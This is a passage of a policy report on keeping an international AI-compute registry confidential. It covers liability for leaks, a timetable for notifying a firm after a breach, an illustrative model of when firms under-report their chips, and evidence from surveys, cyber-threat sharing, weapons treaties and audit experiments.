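The firm has to present initial evidence that OPCW staff disclosed or took its proprietary information without authorisation, and the government then has to disprove the claim. The act makes it US policy to recover any compensation it pays from the foreigners responsible. A compute law should copy this provision but widen it, because it doesn't clearly cover a leak from another government's foreign ministry.

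A firm has less to rely on in Europe, because the EU's data-protection law covers individuals and wouldn't help A recover its losses from a leaked chip order. Applying that law in a case brought by one of the people affected by the Bulgarian hack, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that fear of misuse can itself be damage that deserves compensation, and that the revenue agency had to prove its security was adequate.

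Regulators' fines don't compensate victims, because the money goes to the state. According to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *National Revenue Agency*, a hack of the agency exposed the data of about 6 million people and led to a €2.6 million fine, or about 43 cents per person.

EU institutions can be liable for harm they cause. In *Adams v. Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice ordered the European Commission to pay half the losses of Stanley Adams, who had given it confidential documents about his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission had given the company copies of documents that allowed it to identify Adams, and had failed to warn him after learning that the company might have him prosecuted. Adams bore the other half because he had also been careless. A national authority that waited months to tell A about a leak could face a similar argument.

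For compute, the simplest arrangement would be for A's own government to pay its proven losses and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. If the leak came from a foreign ministry, that ministry's government would pay. If it came from the secretariat, all members would contribute to a common fund, perhaps up to a yearly limit. This would let the organisation keep its immunity and give its members a financial reason to care about its security.

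Proving the loss would be the hardest part. The supplier might have raised its price anyway, and A would be tempted to blame the leak for every bad deal that year. Operator C might have suffered real harm but be unable to afford an economist to calculate it. American tax law partly solves this by letting taxpayers recover at least $1,000 for each unauthorised disclosure, even if they can't prove a larger loss. A registry law could do the same with a higher minimum.

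### A timetable for a compute registry

Suppose a journalist calls the secretariat on 1 March 2027 with details of a chip delivery planned for A's smallest site, and the details match A's file. The proposed deadlines below run from that call. The early ones are much stricter than the OPCW's because an early warning is more useful to A than a complete one.

| Deadline | Date | Who acts | What they do |
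|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1 March | Secretariat | Block suspect accounts and preserve the access logs |
| 24 hours | 2 March | Secretariat | Tell A's national authority which fields may have leaked, even if nothing is certain |
| 48 hours | 3 March | National authority | Tell A, which can change the delivery date and route |
| 7 days | 8 March | Director-General | Open an investigation or explain in writing why not; remove suspects from related work |
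| 14 days | 15 March | Secretariat | Tell the authority and A which of A's records were exposed and for how long |
| 30 days | 31 March | Independent assessors | Decide whether states can keep sending firm-level data |
| 90 days | 30 May | Investigators | Issue a final or progress report, with a summary for A |
| 120 days | 29 June | Director-General | If the report is final, decide on discipline and any waiver of immunity |
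| 180 days | 28 August | A's government | Decide A's compensation claim or make a provisional payment |

The 24-hour deadline will produce false alarms. A might delay a shipment at some expense, then learn that the journalist got the details from one of A's own drivers. A warning about chips in transit is worth that risk, but for an old chip count the secretariat could take a few days to check first. EU data-protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator, so 48 hours to reach the firm is demanding but not absurd. By contrast, more than six weeks after the Bulgarian leak, the OECD reported that the revenue agency was still working on notifying the people affected.

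Investigators will sometimes want to delay the warning to A, either to catch the leaker or because they suspect A itself. The treaty could allow a delay of a few days if someone outside the investigation approves it. It shouldn't allow a delay past a planned shipment, because the warning would be useless by then.

The secretariat should also refuse to comment to the journalist on any individual figure, true or false, and announce only that it is investigating a possible breach. Confirming the delivery date would turn a rumour into reliable information for a thief, and denying only the false figures would confirm the others.

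## Getting firms to report accurately

A firm that worries about leaks can leave some of its chips out of its registry report. Governments promise confidentiality partly to make this less tempting. It is uncertain whether the promise works, because there is little research on firms and because confidentiality can also make false reports harder to catch.

### The cost of an honest report

Suppose A has 80,000 chips at its largest site and is considering reporting only 60,000. An honest report could leak, and a false one could lead to a penalty. If A cares only about these two costs, it will report truthfully when

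chance of a leak × loss from the leak < chance of detection × penalty

The table uses invented numbers. A leak would cost A $200 million, and the penalty for under-reporting is $20 million.

| Situation | Leak risk | Chance of detection | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of lying | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak secrecy | 5% | 20% | $10 million | $4 million | Under-reports |
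| Strong secrecy | 1% | 20% | $2 million | $4 million | Reports truthfully |
| Strong secrecy that also weakens checks | 1% | 8% | $2 million | $1.6 million | Under-reports |

Cutting the leak risk from 5% to 1% makes A honest, but only while the chance of detection stays above 10%. The same secrecy could easily lower that chance to 8%, which would cancel the benefit. If the national authority stopped showing A's report to electricity planners and foreign governments, fewer people could leak it or notice the missing chips.

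If the chance of detection stays at 20%, the leak risk has to be below 2%, and a few extra copies of the report could push it above that.

A government could raise the penalty instead. With a 5% chance of a leak and a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million. That is still small compared with the roughly $625 million that 20,000 H100s cost at the 2025 price used earlier. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which sets a maximum fine of $10,000 for wilfully failing to answer. The threat of prison would have deterred executives far more. The maximum sentence is one year for wilfully failing to answer, and five years under the general law against lying to federal officials.

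The model leaves out other reasons to hide chips. If a secret training run on the 20,000 unreported chips were worth $30 million to A, A would under-report even with no risk of a leak, because the expected penalty is only $4 million. Confidentiality would not remove that motive. The model also leaves out reasons for honesty. Many firms obey reporting laws without calculating the odds of being caught, and a false report requires engineers and accountants to keep quiet.

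A firm decides how accurately to report based on the leak risk it perceives, which may differ from the actual risk. If it expects the tax office to get the report, it will count that as a loss too.

### What promises do in surveys

Survey researchers have tested promises of confidentiality by randomly giving people different versions. *Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, found no general support for the idea that stronger promises make people more likely to respond. Promises did help slightly when the questions were sensitive.

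Stronger wording in a confidentiality promise can backfire. Mayer (2002), in *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*, describes three experiments from 1992 in which people were less willing to take part in a harmless survey after reading an elaborate promise. The researchers thought the promise led people to expect embarrassing questions. In a 1986 telephone survey, reminding people about confidentiality made them more likely to refuse to state their income.

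Dillman, Singer and Clark sent 30,000 American households census forms with different messages. Telling people that the law required an answer significantly increased returns, even when the message appeared only on the envelope. Changing the confidentiality promise made no significant difference. In the model's terms, people responded to the possible penalty but not to the wording about leaks.

People are also poor judges of what would persuade them. In a 1984 survey that Mayer cites, almost three-quarters of participants thought a promise of confidentiality would increase cooperation, a much larger effect than the experiments found. Officials should therefore be careful when operators say in consultations that they will report only under strict secrecy, because operators may sincerely believe this but be mistaken, and they also have an interest in saying it.

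Firms' willingness to report accurately may depend more on the harm a leak would cause than on its probability. *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, by Couper, Singer and colleagues, describes experiments using hypothetical web surveys and then a real postal survey. Information about the risk of disclosure generally had little effect under normal conditions, but people became less willing to take part when the researchers spelled out the harm disclosure could cause. Operators already know how a leaked chip order would hurt them, so they may be more sensitive to leaks than the average household.

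Technical guarantees of confidentiality have a better record than promises. In a randomised response survey, each person might roll a die in private, answer "yes" on a one, "no" on a six, and truthfully otherwise. The interviewer can't tell what any single answer means but can still estimate the true share of "yes" answers. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, by Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, includes six studies that compared people's answers with known facts. On average, 38% of answers in these studies were still wrong under randomised response, compared with 49% under other methods.

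A registry can't add random noise to A's chip count, because inspectors need the actual number. But the result supports adding safeguards that A's engineers can check, rather than more written reassurance on the form. One such safeguard is encryption that keeps the file unreadable to most officials.

These studies have limited relevance to compute. Most measured whether people answered, not whether they told the truth. They also studied individuals, while A's report would go through lawyers who read the statute. Researchers don't seem to have run comparable experiments that varied the confidentiality promise to firms.

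The nearest evidence is a Supreme Court case about the economic census. The Census Bureau gave businesses a spare copy of their census form to keep. In December 1961, the Court ruled that the St. Regis Paper Company had to hand its copies to the Federal Trade Commission, even though the bureau had to keep the originals secret. According to a 1963 account cited by Mayer, the ruling lowered businesses' confidence in the reporting system. The account gives no figures for false or missing reports, so it doesn't show whether firms changed how they reported. Congress extended the protection to company copies in October 1962. A compute law should protect the copy in A's own files from the start.

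A loss of trust can also stop data collection altogether. West Germany's planned 1983 census met with large protests and more than 1,000 lawsuits. The Constitutional Court suspended it, mainly because the plans for sharing the data protected confidentiality too weakly, and the government held the census in 1987 under a new law. A few compute operators could stop a registry with one successful lawsuit, even without a protest movement.

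### The cyber-threat programme

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts firms' threat reports from public-records laws, shields firms from lawsuits when they share signs of cyberattacks in the approved way, and bars regulators from using the information against a firm's lawful activities. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a free, automated system for exchanging this information. Data-centre operators might ask for similar legal protections.

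Firms could join voluntarily, and few did. The department's inspector general gives the figures in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants outside the federal government | 252 | 117 | 87 |
| Federal participants | 52 | 18 | 18 |
| Threat indicators and defensive measures shared | 12.0 million | 0.8 million | 10.3 million |

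The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It supplied 89% of the data in the collection open to all participants. The number of participants was still about a third of its 2020 peak.

The law stayed in force throughout this decline, so legal protection wasn't enough to keep firms in the programme. Fear of legal trouble also seems an unlikely main cause. Federal agencies have little reason to fear a lawsuit or a regulator, yet their numbers fell by about 65%, almost exactly as much as everyone else's.

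The inspector general mostly blames poor outreach. An earlier report, DHS OIG (2022), found limited progress in improving the quality of the information, so some participants may have decided that taking part wasn't worth the trouble. In its latest review, the office asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all of them private organisations. Those interviewed said they found the system useful, but organisations that reply probably like the programme more than those that left.

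Security did matter in one case, which accounted for most of the decline in 2022. A federal partner that had supplied about 9 million indicators left, and according to FedScoop, the agency running the system attributed the departure to "unspecified security concerns" about transferring data into it. The partner was apparently worried about the system's security rather than its legal protections. A confidentiality statute for compute would similarly fail to reassure operators who distrusted the website where they had to upload their reports.

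There is some evidence that removing legal protection reduces sharing. The act expired on 30 September 2025. CyberScoop's *CISA’s expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025), an opinion piece by the policy head of a security company, reported that sharing through formal channels then fell by more than 70%, citing preliminary data but naming no dataset. The federal government shut down the day after the act expired, and the cybersecurity agency sent most of its staff home, so the fall might have had little to do with the act. If the figure is right and the expiry caused the fall, legal protection may be necessary for sharing but not sufficient.

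The protection has been unreliable since then. A law signed on 3 February 2026 renewed it retroactively until 30 September (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). It is now due to expire on 11 December (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Thirty-five business groups want a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. The House version included one in early November, but the Senate version did not.

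Even if the act lapses, it still protects information that firms shared beforehand. A compute law should do the same or, better, have a secrecy clause that doesn't expire. Otherwise an operator might hold back a report in the weeks before the clause expires to see whether Congress renews it.

### Chemical firms and drug firms

Industry also influences reporting while governments are still negotiating the rules. Chemical firms cooperated in the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention, while American drug firms resisted a similar protocol for biological weapons.

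At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, many chemical associations offered to monitor and regulate themselves to prepare for the Chemical Weapons Convention. In June 1991, the main associations gave negotiators joint proposals for checking that plants weren't making weapons. Greco (1991) argued in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that the associations' involvement could lead to more balanced rules and help build domestic support for the treaty.

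Governments also held trial inspections before the treaty was finished, and Greco thought these helped improve the text. In a trial, a plant manager can learn what inspectors ask for, and negotiators can learn which of the firm's objections are real. For compute, a government could let inspectors count chips in one of A's halls while A's staff tried to work out what the inspectors had learned about its network or customers.

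The chemical industry had reasons to cooperate besides secrecy. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, and the main American industry association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States didn't join. Chemical firms also wanted to distance themselves from poison gas after its use in the Iran–Iraq war. An operator would have less reason to help write a compute treaty if it had nothing to lose from its country staying out.

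The biological weapons talks aimed to add declarations and visits to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. American drug firms objected to routine visits in particular. They feared that inspectors would learn trade secrets and that a visit would lead the public to suspect a firm of making weapons. Their trade association wanted inspections only where there was evidence of a violation.

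The draft protocol's secrecy rules were mostly settled by then. Pearson and Sims (2000), in *Article IV*, reproduce the text from early 2000, when only a few passages on confidentiality were still in dispute. In several ways, the draft was stricter than the OPCW's rules:

- A government could refuse to let a particular employee see confidential information about its territory.
- Secrecy agreements would bind staff for an unlimited time after they left, compared with five years at the OPCW.
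- The organisation could not handle any confidential data until its member states had approved the full set of secrecy rules.
- Staff would need the Director-General's approval to speak to the press or publish anything about the organisation's work.

The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator said the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons. The talks collapsed later that year. The drug firms' objections probably contributed, but the US government also had its own reasons. Among other things, it wanted to protect its biodefence work, and it doubted that the inspections could catch anyone.

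Stronger secrecy rules didn't win over the firms or the government, perhaps partly because the potential loss was so large. A competitor that learns how many tonnes of a chemical a plant produces still has to build its own plant. But a drug firm's most valuable secret may be a living microbe, and an inspector who took a sample could carry away the means of making the product. When the potential loss is that large, even a very small risk of a leak matters.

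A registry of chip ownership is closer to the chemical case, while declarations about what the chips compute are closer to the biological case because they could expose model weights. A government that wants operators to cooperate should negotiate the two separately, so that fears about weights don't block a count of the hardware.

### Wrong reports from honest firms

Firms also misreport or fail to report because they don't know about the duty, misunderstand the form or can't spare the staff. These problems may partly explain why the EU's data-centre database has a low reporting rate even though the EU promises strict secrecy. The OPCW has confidentiality rules too, but importers' and exporters' declarations of the same chemical shipment often don't match, partly because countries use different definitions and dates.

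Firms could misread a compute form. One firm might count 3,000 chips in a storeroom that another would leave out, or the owner and the facility operator might both report the same rack. Clear definitions would prevent more of these errors than a stronger secrecy clause. The authority could also send each firm a form already filled in with its suppliers' figures for sales to it, and ask the firm to correct them.

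Inspectors can partly distinguish mistakes from concealment by the direction of the errors. If they count chips at 100 sites and find 15 reports that are too high and 15 that are too low, confusion is a likely cause. If 28 are too low and only two are too high, many of the firms are probably hiding chips. If they are hiding them for fear of leaks, the errors should be mostly in sensitive fields, while addresses and opening dates should be mostly correct. Inspectors can't use this method when a firm hides a whole site, because there is no report to compare.

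### The case for more eyes on the data

Some people would argue instead that firms report more accurately when outsiders can see their reports. Greco makes a related point about the IAEA, warning that overly strict secrecy could hamper the transparency that gives people confidence in a treaty. By 1991, the agency had faced few alleged breaches of confidentiality but growing calls to tell the public more.

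Tax data provide some support for this view. Norway had long let people look up one another's taxable income, and in 2001 the lists became searchable online. Erlend Bø, Joel Slemrod and Thor Thoresen estimated in 2015 that online search raised the income reported by business owners by about 3%. Neighbours can notice when someone who declares a tiny income buys a new boat, which a tax inspector would miss.

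Publication can also distort reports. Japan used to publish the incomes of companies that earned above a threshold, and Makoto Hasegawa and colleagues found in 2013 that some firms just above it under-reported to stay off the list. They found no evidence that firms reported less income on average after Japan stopped publishing. Publishing only data centres with more than 50,000 chips would give A a similar reason to report 49,000.

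The public can help only if it has something to compare the report with. Residents can see a new building or a substation, but they can't count chips. Publishing A's chip count would therefore make a leak certain without making detection much more likely. Publishing its address and yearly energy use would harm A much less. A grid engineer might then notice that the site uses too much electricity for the equipment it has declared to the authority, though this would help only if the engineer could report it.

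Keeping sensitive fields from the public while giving officials strong powers to check them could combine the advantages of confidentiality and verification. American income tax works this way. All returns are secret, but their accuracy depends heavily on what else the IRS can see. The IRS estimates that taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when an employer reports it and withholds the tax, and about 55% when there is little or no outside reporting. For compute, chip makers' sales records could provide a similar outside check, although they would miss chips that a firm bought second-hand.

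Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different system in an experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked again, none of which required publishing each factory's results. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

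A compute authority could choose the auditors who count a firm's chips and pay them from a common fund to which the firm contributes. If the firm hired its own auditor, the auditor would know it could lose next year's contract by reporting a count the firm didn't like.

National checks fail if the national authority doesn't want accurate reports. It might accept a firm's false report because that would let the country exceed a treaty limit without anyone having to forge a document. Inspectors from the international body receiving the data therefore need to be able to count chips themselves, and the firm's engineers need a safe way to contact those inspectors without going through the national authority.

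More inspectors and auditors also mean more people who could leak the data. Suppose that, in the invented example, the extra staff raise the leak risk from 1% to 1.5% and the chance of detecting a false report from 8% to 20%. An honest report would then cost A an expected $3 million and a false one $4 million, so A would report all 80,000 chips. If the extra staff raised the leak risk above 2%, A would go back to reporting 60,000.
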